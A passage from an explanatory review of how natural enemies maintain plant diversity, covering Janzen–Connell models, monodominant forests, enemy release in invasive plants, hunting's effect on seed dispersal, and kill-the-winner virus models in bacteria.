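A species that is 1% worse can therefore persist among as many as 900 others, but one that is 20% worse can persist among only about 45. Widening the zone to 25 trees raises the limit from about 180 to about 500 for a species that is 5% worse.

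Enemies also restrain a species that leaves 1% more descendants than the rest. In a forest of 300 species with a zone of nine trees, that species stops spreading when it is about a third more common than the average species.

### When species differ in fitness

In real forests, many species differ from the average in fitness, not just one. Chisholm and Fung (2020), in *Janzen-Connell Effects Are a Weak Impediment to Competitive Exclusion*, compared models with and without these differences. They confirmed that when all species have equal fitness, enemies maintain very many species, and more in larger communities. When fitness varied, enemies maintained substantially fewer species, and adding trees to the community helped much less.

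A simple calculation shows why. If trees stand at random, a species with a share *p* of the forest has no tree near a given gap with a probability of about e^(−*Ep*). Let *Y* be its fitness, meaning the number of seedlings per adult that could compete for gaps if there were no enemies. A species that spreads has fewer gaps open to it, and it stops spreading when

*Y* × e^(−*Ep*) = *W*

where *W* is the same for all species that persist. Any species with a fitness below *W* dies out. Each survivor's share is ln(*Y*/*W*)/*E*, and because the shares add up to 1, the values of ln(*Y*/*W*) for all the survivors must add up to *E*. The exclusion zone therefore sets a limit on the total fitness differences that the forest can hold. The number of trees does not appear in this condition, so a larger forest does not relax it.

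Suppose the zone covers nine trees and 300 species have fitness values spread evenly from 10% below the average to 10% above it. The weakest species disappear first, which raises the average fitness of the rest and puts the next weakest at risk. The losses stop when about 165 species remain.

Fitness differences on Barro Colorado Island may be much larger. *The functional form of specialised predation* reports that Chisholm and Fung estimated their standard deviation at about 1.0 on the logarithmic scale, which gives a species one standard deviation above the middle 2.7 times the fitness of a typical species. With differences that large, the same zone would keep only about 20 of 300 species. Because fitness varies widely in nature, Chisholm and Fung concluded that Janzen–Connell effects probably have little potential to maintain diversity and do not yet explain why tropical forests are so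 diverse.

This conclusion depends heavily on the estimated differences in fitness between species. Much smaller differences could produce the large contrasts in abundance seen in real forests. With a zone of nine trees, a species that makes up 3% of the forest needs to be only about 30% fitter than one that makes up 0.03%. Large differences in the number of new trees may also overstate differences in fitness. A species that produces half as many recruits a year as another but lives twice as long leaves as many descendants, yet a model in which adults of all species die at the same rate would treat it as less fit.

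### Harm that adds up and fades with distance

In *The functional form of specialised predation* (2022), Daniel Smith responded to the pessimistic results by changing how the harm is modelled. Several earlier models, including those of Levi's team and of Chisholm and Fung, assume that enemies kill a fixed proportion of seedlings within a fixed distance of an adult, however many adults are there. Smith compared this assumption with three alternatives, in which the harm adds up over neighbouring adults, fades with distance, or does both.

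It matters whether the harm from nearby adults adds up, because otherwise the harm has a ceiling. Suppose enemies kill 70% of the seedlings near one adult, and further adults make no difference. Even a species with trees everywhere then loses only 70% of its seedlings, so a competitor with less than 30% of its fitness cannot persist. If 300 species differ as much as Chisholm and Fung estimate, only about a dozen have at least 30% of the fittest one's fitness, and no exclusion zone, however wide, could keep more. If the harm adds up, two adults leave 9% of the seedlings alive and three leave less than 3%, so a species' losses keep growing as it spreads.

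Harm that fades gradually with distance from the parent tree helps species coexist most when it is severe. If enemies already kill nearly every seedling within a few metres, extra harm there has almost no effect, but the same harm spread over a wider area reaches more gaps.

In Smith's version, harm falls with distance *x* from an adult as e^(−*x*/*v*), so at *v* metres it is about 37% of its value at the trunk. If there are *g* adults per square metre, the total harm that one tree spreads is equivalent to full-strength harm on

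*E* = 2π*gv*²

sites. Barro Colorado Island has about 86,000 plants of reproductive size on 50 hectares, so *g* is 0.172. An earlier study of seedlings there found the best fit for a similar measure of distance at 5 metres and the second best at 10 metres. These values give *E* = 27 and *E* = 108, much larger than a zone of nine.

Solving the equations for 300 species gives the approximate numbers below. The two right-hand columns assume that harm adds up and that a single adult kills 70% of the seedlings on its own site. All three columns assume that seeds scatter widely.

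| Standard deviation of log fitness | Species left with total exclusion from a zone of nine trees | Species left if harm adds up, *v* = 5 m | Species left if harm adds up, *v* = 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 125 | 240 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 90 | 215 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 55 | 145 |

Harm of this kind can therefore keep many more species than the fixed zone can, though not all 300 if fitness differs as much as the Panamanian estimate implies. Smith concluded that it could maintain moderately high richness in forests such as the one on Barro Colorado Island if the harm adds up, kills a large share of seedlings near adults, and reaches many neighbouring sites.

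There is reasonably good evidence that seedlings suffer strong harm near adults of their own species. Smith cites an average reduction in survival of about 63%, and nearly total mortality in one Amazonian forest. How far the harm extends is less certain. An earlier study on Barro Colorado Island measured harmful effects up to 30 metres from adults, but they were not statistically significant beyond about 15 metres.

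The result also depends on the density of trees, and the figure of 86,000 adults includes shrubs and small trees. Canopy trees are much sparser, so if their enemies spread no farther than a shrub's, those enemies reach fewer of the sites where another canopy tree could grow. But larger trees probably spread their enemies over a larger area, and the calculation leaves out the harm that saplings and seedlings do to each other.

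Field evidence only partly supports the assumption that harm adds up. Detto and colleagues found in 2019 that the harm to seedling survival grows less than proportionally with the number of adults. Smith tested only the two extremes, so the number of species that realistic harm could maintain probably lies between his two results. His equations also leave out chance, which can eliminate the weaker species once they are rare.

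Limited seed dispersal weakens the rare-species advantage in models where only the nearest adult counts. If the harm from several adults adds up, the seedlings of a common species suffer from their parent and from other adults of their species nearby, while those of a rare species usually suffer only from their parent. Limited dispersal then makes little difference to the number of species in Smith's model.

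Overlapping harm can also hide the effect from researchers looking for Janzen's curve. In *Adult conspecific density affects Janzen-Connell patterns by modulating the recruitment exclusion zones*, Bonanomi, Bobrovskikh and colleagues (2023) placed between 1 and 200 adult trees of one species at random in a simulated plot of about two hectares. Each tree made the soil around it worse for its own seedlings. Around a lone tree that did strong harm, seedlings were often densest some distance away, as Janzen described. With 200 trees and the strongest harm, this pattern appeared in only 19.4% of the simulations. The harmful zones had merged, and the number of seedlings usually kept rising to the edge of the area measured, about 50 metres from the central tree. A survey that counted only peaks would therefore find fewer of them where the species limited itself most.

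### When species differ in susceptibility

Species differ in how susceptible they are to their natural enemies. These differences weaken the advantage of being rare when the common species tolerate their enemies best, and they put susceptible species at a disadvantage if their seeds fall close to the parent plant. Stump and Comita (2018), in *Interspecific variation in conspecific negative density dependence*, concluded that the two effects together may make a community less stable.

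Equations from a later model by the same researchers show how small the tolerable differences are. Let *p* be the total harm that one adult's enemies do over the surrounding sites, and let *q*, between 0 and 1, measure how much the area where a tree's seeds fall overlaps with the area where its enemies live. A seed loses about *pq* of its chance of survival to its parent's enemies, whether its species is common or rare. In a forest of *S* species, a seed of an average species loses a further *p*/*S* to the enemies of other adults of its species, and only this part of the harm disappears when the species becomes rare.

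A species that is more susceptible than average by a fraction *x* pays an extra cost of about *xpq*. It can recover from rarity only if this cost is smaller than the benefit, which requires roughly

*x* < 1/(*qS*)

If *q* is 0.1 and the forest has ten species, a species can be up to twice as susceptible as the average and still recover. With 300 species, it can be only about 3% more susceptible than the average. A species more susceptible than that needs some other advantage, such as more seeds, to recover. If seeds scatter so widely that *q* is almost zero, susceptibility hardly affects recovery from rarity, as in the model that ignores location.

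Field estimates of variation far exceed a margin of 3%. In the census of 23 sites, the standard deviation among species at a typical tropical site was larger than the average effect, and the rarer tropical species tended to be more sensitive. This pattern weakens the benefit in Stump and Comita's model. When they used estimates from a Panamanian forest in it, the resulting inequalities threatened the persistence of many species.

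Those species are still in the forest, so either they are declining very slowly or the comparison misses something that protects them. The census measured how much one more neighbour raises the death rate of saplings over a few years, while susceptibility in the model covers the whole period from seed to adult. A species that loses more saplings near its own kind may lose fewer seeds. Some of the measured variation may also be temporary, and susceptible species may compensate by growing faster or producing more seeds. Stump called the model "a caricature of the life of a tree" in *Yale researchers poke holes in tropical forest diversity theory* (Yale Daily News, 2018).

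### When seeds travel different distances

The average distance that seeds travel can differ tenfold between tree species in the same forest. Stump and Comita (2020), in *Differences among species in seed dispersal and conspecific neighbor effects*, found that species whose seeds travel farther have three advantages. More of their seedlings escape the parent's enemies, their adults are less clustered, and their seedlings compete less with siblings for the same gap. These advantages do not depend on whether a species is rare, so they widen fitness differences without giving poor dispersers any compensating advantage.

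Clustering also weakens the benefit of being rare. In one simulation, the researchers measured how often sites 30 metres from an adult held another tree of its species. For the species with the shortest dispersal, an average of 14 metres, such sites were 1.52 times as likely as a random site to hold one when the species occupied 15% of the forest, and 3.87 times as likely when it occupied 3%. Multiplying these figures gives local shares of about 23% and 12%, so making the species five times rarer across the forest only halved its share near its own adults. The species with the longest dispersal, about 48 metres, benefited somewhat more from being rare, as its local share fell from 18% to 7%.

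A trade-off between dispersal and resistance to enemies could cancel much of this inequality, and there is some evidence that such a trade-off exists. Small seeds are more vulnerable to enemies and may travel farther. Fast-growing species also tend to disperse their seeds farther and invest less in defence.

Competition can create the trade-off between dispersal and susceptibility. In simulations with randomly assigned values for both traits, species with short dispersal and high susceptibility often died out, and the survivors showed the trade-off. A correlation between the two traits in a real forest would therefore be evidence that enemies affect which species persist, but it would not show how many species had already died out. These simulations used only seven or eight species, and the same fitness difference is harder to offset among hundreds.

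### Do adult trees keep their distance?

All these models assume that deaths among seeds and seedlings affect where adults grow. If so, adults of the same species should stand farther apart than they would without those deaths. But trees of most species on Barro Colorado Island grow in loose clusters, which seems to be the opposite pattern.

Kalyuzhny, Lake and colleagues (2023), in *Pervasive within-species spatial repulsion among adult tropical trees*, argued that a species' clustering should be compared with the clustering that limited dispersal alone would produce, rather than treated as evidence by itself. Seeds fall near their parents, so a species would be clustered even if it had no harmful effect on its own kind.

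Quanta Magazine's *‘Species Repulsion’ Enables High Biodiversity in Tropical Trees* (2023) describes how the team made that comparison. A model that placed trees at random spread them out more than in the real forest. The team then simulated births, deaths and seed dispersal, using distances estimated from nets that catch falling seeds. This model clustered the trees more tightly than the real adults, as if something had thinned out the real clusters.

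Adults of dozens of species showed strong repulsion, in some cases to distances of about 100 metres. In further simulations, Kalyuzhny and colleagues could reproduce repulsion this strong only if neighbours of the same species did considerably more harm than neighbours of other species. The harm could act over a shorter distance than the repulsion, because each tree keeps its own species out of its immediate surroundings. This affects where the next tree of that species can grow, which in turn affects the one after that.

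Ryan Chisholm objected that the team may have underestimated how far seeds travel. Birds or wind occasionally carry a seed a very long way, and nets in a 50-hectare plot will rarely catch one. If seeds travel that far often enough, the real clusters would be looser than the simulated ones even without any harm. Quanta Magazine reports that he still sees the findings as consistent with earlier work on negative density dependence. He expects aerial tree counts over much larger areas to make the patterns clearer. Kalyuzhny's team planned to analyse other forest plots, and Annette Ostling, a team member, told the University of Texas at Austin that comparing tropical and temperate forests was an important next step.

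If the seed distances are accurate, this is some of the best evidence that harm at early stages persists into the adult population, but it doesn't show that the harm is strong enough to maintain diversity. In a forest that followed the rules of Levi's simulation, adults of the same species would still be spaced apart even while a species that was 5% worse at filling gaps was dying out.

### From seedling deaths to the whole forest

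Field researchers measure how neighbours affect individual plants, while theories of coexistence concern whole populations. LaManna and colleagues note that relatively few studies have connected the two.

Seedling deaths matter most for the forest when they change which species has a well-grown sapling ready to fill a gap. Suppose five seedlings of species A and five of species B grow beneath a tree that is about to die, and enemies kill four of A's. If every remaining seedling has the same chance of filling the gap, A's chance falls from one half to one sixth. Levi's team, Smith, and Stump and Comita all use lotteries of this kind. But if the tallest seedling always wins, and the tallest is A's survivor, A fills the gap with or without the four deaths.

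*Memories of Trees Past* uses field data in a model that links seedling survival to adult trees. The model is a two-species version of the gap lottery, applied to ash and oak in two forests in the eastern United States and to red maple and red oak in a third. Its most likely outcome was that one species excluded the other. But the model included differences in survival only at the seedling stage. A species whose seedlings do badly may do better as a sapling or an adult, and the paired species still grow together in these forests.

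A species that would die out in an isolated forest can persist in a 50-hectare plot if seeds keep arriving from elsewhere, so its presence there is weak evidence that enemies protect it. *The functional form of specialised predation* cites work by May and colleagues suggesting that this immigration can mask Janzen–Connell effects on diversity.

Enemies may not have to maintain all the diversity alone. Cinoğlu et al. (2025) combined a model with forest data and found that small disturbances, followed by competition for light, may be important in allowing groups of trees with different strategies to coexist, from fast-growing to long-lived species. If competition for light allows these groups to coexist, enemies need to offset only the fitness differences within each group, which are probably smaller than those across the whole forest.

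## When do species escape their enemies, and do the enemies catch up?

Some plants become common even though specialist enemies attack them. A tree can drop more seeds at once than its enemies can eat, and a plant that people carry to another continent can leave most of its enemies behind. How much a species gains by escaping depends on how soon its enemies catch up.

### Escape by numbers

Many trees, including oaks, produce few seeds in most years and then a very heavy crop, at the same time as others of their species over a large area. Ecologists call this masting. According to *Effectiveness of predator satiation in masting oaks*, the best-supported explanation is that seed eaters starve in the lean years and cannot finish the seeds in the heavy ones.

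Suppose the seed eaters in a patch of forest can eat 1,500 seeds a year. If the trees drop 2,000 seeds every year, 500 survive each time, or 2,500 over five years. If the trees drop nothing for four years and 10,000 seeds in the fifth, 8,500 survive. The real number would be higher, because animals that live only on those seeds would have starved during the four years without them.

Satiation can reverse the Janzen–Connell effect, making a seed safer where its species is plentiful. If each tree drops 100 seeds and the seed eaters of each species can eat 1,500, a species with 100 trees loses 15% of its seeds, while a species with 10 trees loses all of them. A rare species avoids this disadvantage if the seed eaters are generalists and all the trees fruit in the same year, because its seeds are then hidden among the rest.

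Large seed crops can satiate even specialist seed predators. In a ten-year survey of cedars, *Spatial and temporal patterns of a pulsed resource dynamically drive the distribution* found that specialists infested a smaller share of the seeds in mast years, when trees produce unusually large crops, than in the years between. *Trait‐Mediated Seed Predation and Dispersal Are Regulated by Seed Abundance* reports that rodents harvested the seeds of three Chinese oaks most slowly in 2017, when seeds were most abundant. But in *Empty Seeds Are Not Always Bad*, wood mice ate a larger share of the seeds when there were more of them, though more seeds were still left over because the crop was so much bigger. Satiation also works less well for masting oaks where many of them grow close together, which suggests that a dense stand can feed enough enemies to offset part of the benefit of masting.

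In Borneo, hundreds of tree species fruit together after years with little or no fruit. According to *Limited contributions of plant pathogens to density‐dependent seedling mortality*, ecologists expected weak Janzen–Connell effects there because heavy crops lower the death rate where seeds are densest, and because the bearded pigs that eat many of the seeds are not specialists. In that study, pathogens also contributed little to the deaths of crowded seedlings. Yet *Distance and density dependence in two native Bornean dipterocarp species* reports that seedlings of two mast-fruiting trees still survived less well near adults of their own species. A tree that produces more seeds than animals can eat may therefore lose its seedlings to something else a few months later.

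### Forests that one species dominates

A hectare of lowland tropical forest can hold more than 250 tree species, but every tropical region also has monodominant patches, where a single species makes up at least 60% of the canopy trees. *Rarity of monodominance in hyperdiverse Amazonian forests* reports that early explorers were puzzled to find them on the white sands of the upper Rio Negro and in northern Brazil. These patches are a problem for the Janzen–Connell hypothesis because a species that common should have more enemies than any other.

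The tree *Gilbertiodendron dewevrei* forms such forests across the Congo basin. Glick, Umunay and colleagues (2023) report in *The spatial propagation and increasing dominance of Gilbertiodendron dewevrei (Fabaceae)* that it can make up 63% to 90% of the canopy over blocks of up to several thousand hectares, often with a sharp boundary between these blocks and ordinary mixed forest. *Soil Does Not Explain Monodominance in a Central African Tropical Forest* rejects the obvious explanation that the tree grows where the soil suits it.

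*Gilbertiodendron* is also a masting tree, producing a heavy crop of roughly 30-gram seeds every three to five years, so it might escape its enemies by satiating them. *Seed, seedling and sub-canopy survival in monodominant and mixed forests* (1995) tested this in the Ituri Forest, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The study compared *Gilbertiodendron* with *Julbernardia seretii*, another masting tree, which is common in the mixed forest but does not take it over. It measured seed survival at high and low densities, distinguished mammal damage from insect damage, and followed tagged seedlings for ten years.

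The heavy crops satiated the mammals, which are generalists, but not the specialised beetles, which destroyed the most seeds. Seeds of *Julbernardia* survived better where they were dense, but those of *Gilbertiodendron*, the dominant species, did not. *Gilbertiodendron* gained its advantage later, because its seedlings lived longer in deep shade and a greater proportion of its trees reached the larger sizes below the canopy. It therefore seems to dominate because it tolerates its losses rather than escaping them.

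The beetles' behaviour also helps explain why they fail to check *Gilbertiodendron*. The Ituri study found no significant difference in its seed survival between dense and sparse patches. If this holds across the forest, the beetles kill a large but roughly constant share of its seeds, which gives rarer species no advantage in the two-species model.

The root fungi of *Gilbertiodendron* may help too. They are ectomycorrhizal fungi, which grow around the tips of roots and supply the tree with nutrients. *Dicymbe corymbosa*, a tree that forms similar forests in Guyana, also has them. Comita and Stump note that in temperate and subtropical forests, a tree's susceptibility to its enemies seems to depend partly on which type of root fungus it has. The Ituri study did not address whether the fungi protect *Gilbertiodendron* seedlings.

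The dominant tree is still spreading, but slowly. Glick and colleagues mapped it in three 10-hectare plots in the Ituri region, using censuses from 1994 to 2007, and estimated that its patches advance into mixed forest by 0.31 metres a year on average. At that rate, a patch edge would take more than 3,000 years to move a kilometre. The seeds are too heavy to travel far, and most land within 10 metres of the parent's crown. The researchers had to choose where to draw the edge of each patch, but an earlier analysis of two of the three censuses gave almost the same speed, 0.34 metres a year.

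Other tree species persist at low abundance in monodominant forests. *Mixed-Forest Species Establishment in a Monodominant Forest in Central Africa* reports that mixed forest has more tree species than monodominant forest in plots of 25 by 25 metres, but that the two have similar numbers over 10 hectares. Monodominant forests are therefore good evidence that enemies do not always stop a tree from becoming very common, but weaker evidence that a dominant tree drives the others out.

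### Leaving enemies behind

Introduced plants usually arrive as seeds or a few healthy specimens, without many of their diseases and insects. According to the enemy release hypothesis, this is one reason some of them become invasive. White campion, for example, has two specialist enemies in Europe, a seed predator and a fungus that infects its flowers, and both are scarce or absent in North America, where the plant has spread widely.

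Mitchell and Power (2003) tested the idea on 473 plants chosen at random from all the European flowering plants that now grow wild in the United States (described in Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2010, *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants' introduced and native ranges*). For each plant, they counted the viruses and three groups of fungi (rusts, smuts and powdery mildews) that databases listed on it in Europe and in the United States. On average, a plant had 84% fewer fungi and 24% fewer viruses in its new range. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* reports that plants that had lost more of their pathogens were also more often listed as noxious or invasive.

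These counts of pathogen species don't measure harm, because a plant could lose nine mild fungi but keep the one that kills its seedlings. Experiments in both ranges can measure it. Reinhart and colleagues did this in 2003 with black cherry, the American tree whose seedlings die from soil disease near adults at home. In north-western Europe, where the tree is invasive, its seedlings establish readily close to adults, and soil from under those adults made seedlings grow better.

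Invaders can escape some kinds of enemy but not others. *Escape from natural enemies depends on the enemies, the invader, and competition* studied tansy, a European plant that has invaded the United States, and Canada goldenrod, which has invaded Europe. The researchers grew both plants on both continents, separately and together, with and without insecticide, and tested sterilised and live soil in greenhouses. Tansy escaped its insects but not the harmful soil organisms, and its escape from insects depended on whether goldenrod was growing beside it. Goldenrod escaped the soil organisms but not the insects. A survey of only insects, or only fungi, would have found that one plant had escaped its enemies and the other had not.

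### How long does the escape last?

An introduced plant gains enemies when species from its native range arrive later and when local species begin to attack it. Both happen by chance, so the plant should gain more enemies the longer it stays and the more places it reaches.

Mitchell and colleagues examined this using the 124 of the 473 plants for which they could find dates of introduction and other data. Plants that arrived 400 years ago had about six times as many pathogens as those that arrived 40 years ago. The most widespread had about 21 times as many as the least widespread, and plants with a history of farming had more than five times as many as the rest. Height, leaf structure and tolerance of poor soils explained little of the variation in pathogen numbers in the new range, although tolerance of poor soils mattered in Europe. The researchers also allowed for how much scientists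 had studied each plant, since well-studied plants have more recorded diseases.

Even the plants that had been in North America longest, for about 400 years, still had 60% fewer recorded pathogens there than in Europe. Pathogen numbers showed no sign of levelling off, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a plant might need something like a thousand years to acquire a full set. That is slow compared with how fast many invaders multiply. But the study compared different plants introduced at different times rather than following each species over time.

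Enemies seem to have caught up sooner with introduced trees in Britain. *Advancing the science of microbial symbiosis to support invasive species management* cites a study by Strong and Levin, which found that these trees had as many fungal parasites as native trees 300 years after their introduction. The two findings use different baselines, because Strong and Levin compared introduced trees with native ones, and Mitchell's team compared each plant with the same species in its native range. Enemies also catch up sooner when an introduced plant has native relatives nearby. Introduced clovers growing alongside native clovers had as much disease as the natives did, presumably because the local pathogens were already adapted to clover.

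More pathogen species do not necessarily mean more harm, but soil experiments also suggest that enemies catch up. Diez and colleagues reported in 2010 that negative soil feedback on non-native plants becomes stronger over time. Mitchell's team lists a 2007 study by Hawkes among the evidence that the benefit of enemy release fades.

Stiltgrass, an Asian grass, covers the floor of many forests in the eastern United States. Botanists first recorded it in the country in 1919, but its populations there acquired leaf spot diseases only in the past few decades. The main cause is the fungus *Bipolaris gigantea*, which reduces the grass's growth and seed production in the field, according to *Emerging fungal pathogen of an invasive grass* (Kendig, Svahnström and colleagues, 2021).

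Kendig and colleagues tested whether the fungus would help native grasses compete. They planted one native grass seedling in each pot with 0, 2, 10, 50 or 100 stiltgrass plants, and sprayed half of the pots with spores. Lesions appeared on stiltgrass in 94% of the sprayed pots that contained it, but only about 8% of stiltgrass leaves had them in pots with two stiltgrass plants. After 51 days, the disease had not reduced the weight of the stiltgrass or its effect on the native plants. When the native grasses grew without stiltgrass, the disease increased the growth of one species, reduced that of another and did not affect the third. A single dose of spores over one summer cannot reproduce an epidemic that returns every year, so the experiment does not contradict the field results. But it does not support the idea that the disease frees native plants from competition.

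Epidemics now occur every year across the central part of stiltgrass's invaded range. Lane, Wojan and colleagues (2026), in *Foliar pathogen epidemic slows decomposition of invasive plant litter*, collected the grass's dead leaves and stems at five diseased and five healthy sites in an Indiana wildlife refuge, and found plenty at every site. Thick litter is one way the grass smothers native seedlings. By June, 54% of the leaf material from healthy sites remained, compared with 80% from diseased sites, although total litter, including stems, decayed at a similar speed. Slower leaf decay could prolong the smothering, but it could also help the fungus survive until the next crop of stiltgrass.

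Ecologists have proposed that accumulating pathogens may slow an invasion, stop it and eventually reverse it. *Virulence and Host Range of Fungi Associated With the Invasive Plant* calls this the pathogen accumulation and invasive decline hypothesis, and cites as evidence both stiltgrass and research in which emerging pathogens suppressed invaders and let native species recover. Stiltgrass has lost some of its vigour, but it still produces abundant litter at diseased sites, so an epidemic can recur every year without removing the invader.

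The fungi that an invader collects may also harm its neighbours. *Virulence and community dynamics of fungal species with vertical and horizontal transmission* tested 184 disease-causing fungi from the invasive shrub *Ageratina adenophora* on nine native plants, and all but 12 could harm at least one of them. The fungi did more damage to the invader than to the natives, so they might still favour the natives. Animals that eat many kinds of plant can favour the invader instead. White-tailed deer in the United States prefer native plants to stiltgrass, which may help the grass to spread, although researchers disagree about this.

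### Hunting and the loss of seed dispersers

People can also weaken the check on common trees by hunting. Hunters mostly target large birds and mammals, which swallow fruit and carry the seeds away. Without these animals, nearly all the seeds of many trees fall beneath their parents, which removes much of the rare-species advantage in the models. Comita and Stump expect tree diversity to decline as a result, with the greatest losses among species most susceptible to their enemies and those that depend on large animals to spread their seeds. Trees whose seeds travel by wind should gain.

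Hunting removes seed eaters as well as seed carriers. *Effects of Seed Predators of Different Body Size on Seed Mortality* reports an experiment in a logged forest in Borneo, in which researchers swapped seeds between pairs of trees of different species and kept out animals of different sizes. Small seed eaters took more of the seeds under their own mother tree, and more where seeds were dense, as Janzen would have predicted. Large ones took more of the seeds from the other species, at any density. If hunters remove only the large animals, the remaining seed eaters may be those that help maintain diversity, so the net effect of hunting is harder to predict than the loss of seed carriers alone suggests.

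African ebony seems to be a clear case of a tree that suffers when animals no longer spread its seeds. Forest elephants eat its fruits, each containing up to ten seeds about 5 centimetres long, and leave the seeds in their dung. Deblauwe, Luskin and colleagues (2025, *Declines of ebony and ivory are inextricably linked in an African rainforest*) mapped every ebony tree taller than 1.3 metres in four plots of 4 square kilometres each in Cameroon. Two plots were in a reserve that still had some elephants, and two were in heavily hunted forests with none left.

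Small saplings made up 47% of the ebony trees in the reserve and 15% in the hunted forests. The team also used genetic tests to find the saplings' mothers. In the hunted forests, 31% of the small saplings stood within 20 metres of their mother, compared with 3% in the reserve, where most mothers were outside the plot. This fits the Janzen–Connell hypothesis, which predicts fewer young trees where seeds land closer to their mothers.

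To test that explanation, the team laid ebony seeds on the ground in one plot of each kind, 2, 20 and 50 metres from adult ebony trees and in groups of either 2 or 20. They counted the surviving seeds after two months and the surviving seedlings after two years. Survival did not improve with distance from the adults. The estimates were slightly lower farther away, but too uncertain to establish a trend. Seed density made no difference to germination.

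A further experiment suggested that the saplings were missing for lack of elephant dung. The team placed seeds on the forest floor inside fruits, bare, or in elephant dung. Animals, mostly pouched rats, were 8.5 times as likely to take bare seeds as seeds in dung. They took seeds inside fruits least often, but those seeds rarely did well afterwards. In cages that kept mammals out, bare seeds and seeds in dung were both three times as likely to germinate as seeds left in the fruit, because they had lost their pulp. Elephants helped by removing the pulp and hiding the seeds in dung, although passing through the gut lowered germination by about 12%.

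Deblauwe and colleagues conclude that the loss of this protection may entirely explain the decline. The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than the evidence for that claim, because the study compared only two hunted forests with two protected ones and ran the dung experiment in just one of the four. Hunting has also nearly eliminated forest antelopes from the hunted forest where seedlings were tested. Antelopes ate about 20% of the experimental seedlings in the reserve but almost none in the hunted forest, so seedlings survived better there. The experiment also lasted only two years, while small saplings can be up to 50 years old. Seedlings now grow densely under female ebony trees in the hunted forests, and crowding or disease could still thin them.

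Ebony is shade-tolerant and has large seeds. Ecologists have linked both traits to weak harm from neighbours of the same species, so other trees that elephants disperse may respond differently. Still, the study suggests that when a tree in a hunted forest loses its dispersers and its saplings become scarce, the scarcity may be unrelated to enemies around the parent trees.

### Forest fragments and a changing climate

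Clearing part of a forest changes the enemies in the rest. Krishnadas and colleagues found that in Indian forest fragments, fungi and insects no longer raised seedling diversity near the edges, where it is drier, hotter and brighter. Comita and Stump describe evidence that fragmentation favours generalist enemies over specialists, which should weaken the rare-species advantage further.

Other changes could have the opposite effect. Fragments fill up with fast-growing trees that need light and have weaker defences. If the most common species are also the most susceptible, enemies hold them back more effectively, which could increase diversity. Insect-eating birds may become scarcer in fragments, leaving more insects to attack plants. That would increase diversity if the extra damage to each species were proportional to its abundance, but reduce it if a few species bore most of the damage.

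One fungus lives harmlessly inside an Amazonian palm in the shade but causes disease in bright light, which confines the palm's infected seedlings to shady places. An enemy that a species already carries could therefore start to harm it in a gap or at a forest edge.

Disease depends on the plant, the pathogen and the environment, and climate change is altering the environment everywhere. Warming should make many pathogens more active up to some optimum temperature and less active beyond it. Moisture generally helps pathogens, and when researchers watered seedlings of one tropical tree, more seedlings died of disease. A drier climate might therefore weaken the check that fungi place on common trees, as dry soil did for one group of *Pometia* seedlings in the pot experiment in China. But drought also weakens plants, so a seedling may die of an infection that it would otherwise survive. Comita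 and Stump report that the combined effect of drought and enemies varies with several factors, so drought may weaken the check in some forests and strengthen it in others.

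## Do enemies hold down the common type outside forests?

In some experiments, natural enemies also hold down common types of bacteria, camouflaged moths, freshwater snails and rice. Bacteria and snails breed much faster than trees, so researchers can follow a single type as it becomes more or less common, as Comita and Stump want done in forests.

### Viruses and the fastest-growing bacteria

Seawater contains many kinds of bacteria that live on a few scarce nutrients, so the fastest-growing kind should crowd out the others. Thingstad and Lignell (1997), in *Theoretical models for the control of bacterial growth rate*, assumed that single-celled grazers limit the total number of bacteria, and suggested that viruses control their diversity. In this mechanism, which microbiologists call "kill the winner", a virus that infects one kind of bacterium multiplies as that kind becomes common and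 then kills more of it, which leaves nutrients for slower growers.

Korytowski and Smith (2016), in *Permanence and Stability of a Kill the Winner Model in Marine Ecology*, analysed equations for the idea. Let *H*ᵢ be the density of bacterial strain *i* and *H* the density of all strains together. *P*ᵢ is the harm that the strain's own virus does, and *Z* is the harm that grazers do to every strain. In simplified notation,

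(1/*H*ᵢ) d*H*ᵢ/d*t* = *r*ᵢ − *H* − *P*ᵢ − *Z*

(1/*P*ᵢ) d*P*ᵢ/d*t* = *n*ᵢ(*H*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)

(1/*Z*) d*Z*/d*t* = *k*(*H* − *g*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the strain's growth rate without crowding or enemies, and *n*ᵢ and *k* set how fast the enemies respond. A virus increases only while its host's density is above *v*ᵢ, and the grazers increase only while the total density of bacteria is above *g*. The slowest-growing strain resists viruses.

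At equilibrium, each susceptible strain is at its virus's threshold, *v*ᵢ, and the harm from its virus equals its growth advantage over the resistant strain. With invented values of 0.2 and 0.3 for the two thresholds and 1 for *g*, three strains settle as follows.

| Strain | Growth rate | Density | Harm from its virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 (resistant) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

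The fastest-growing strain is the rarest here. If its growth rate rose to 4, its density would stay at 0.2 and the harm from its virus would double. A strain's abundance depends on how well its virus spreads, not on how fast the strain grows, because these viruses do not hinder each other. In the model of two tree species, crowded enemies did hinder each other, so the better competitor could still be the more common one. Without the viruses, strain 1 would reach a density of 1 and the other two would die out. Grazers alone would not preserve the mixture, because in this model they harm every strain equally.

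Korytowski and Smith proved that the equilibrium is stable and that every population eventually stays above some minimum. The strains could keep cycling with their viruses only if the cycles were timed so exactly that the total number of bacteria never changed, which Korytowski and Smith thought unlikely. Even so, one of their simulations was still oscillating after a million time units, though they did not choose its values to be realistic.

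The result depends on every fast-growing strain having a virus. If a new strain with a growth rate of 3.5 reached the community in the table before any virus that can infect it, it would drive out all three residents, much as introduced plants can spread after leaving their enemies behind. *Sustainable Diversity of Phage-Bacteria Systems* (2023) reports that communities open to such arrivals tend to shift towards faster-growing bacteria.

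*From kill the winner to eliminate the winner in open phage-bacteria systems* (Marantos, Mitarai and Sneppen, 2022) simulates communities of bacteria and the viruses that infect them. In the simulations, a virus that attacked both a fast-growing and a slow-growing strain sometimes eliminated even the fastest strain, presumably because the slow strain kept the virus numerous after the fast one had become rare. The communities still mostly formed specialised pairs of virus and host.

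Experiments partly support the theory. *Viral control of biomass and diversity of bacterioplankton in the deep sea* describes bacteria kept for 12 days with or without viruses. The Shannon index of diversity, which rises with the number of types and with how evenly individuals are spread among them, fell from 5.7 to 4.7 with viruses and to 2.0 without them. An index based on RNA, a rough guide to which bacteria are active, differed less, at 3.9 with viruses and 3.1 without them.

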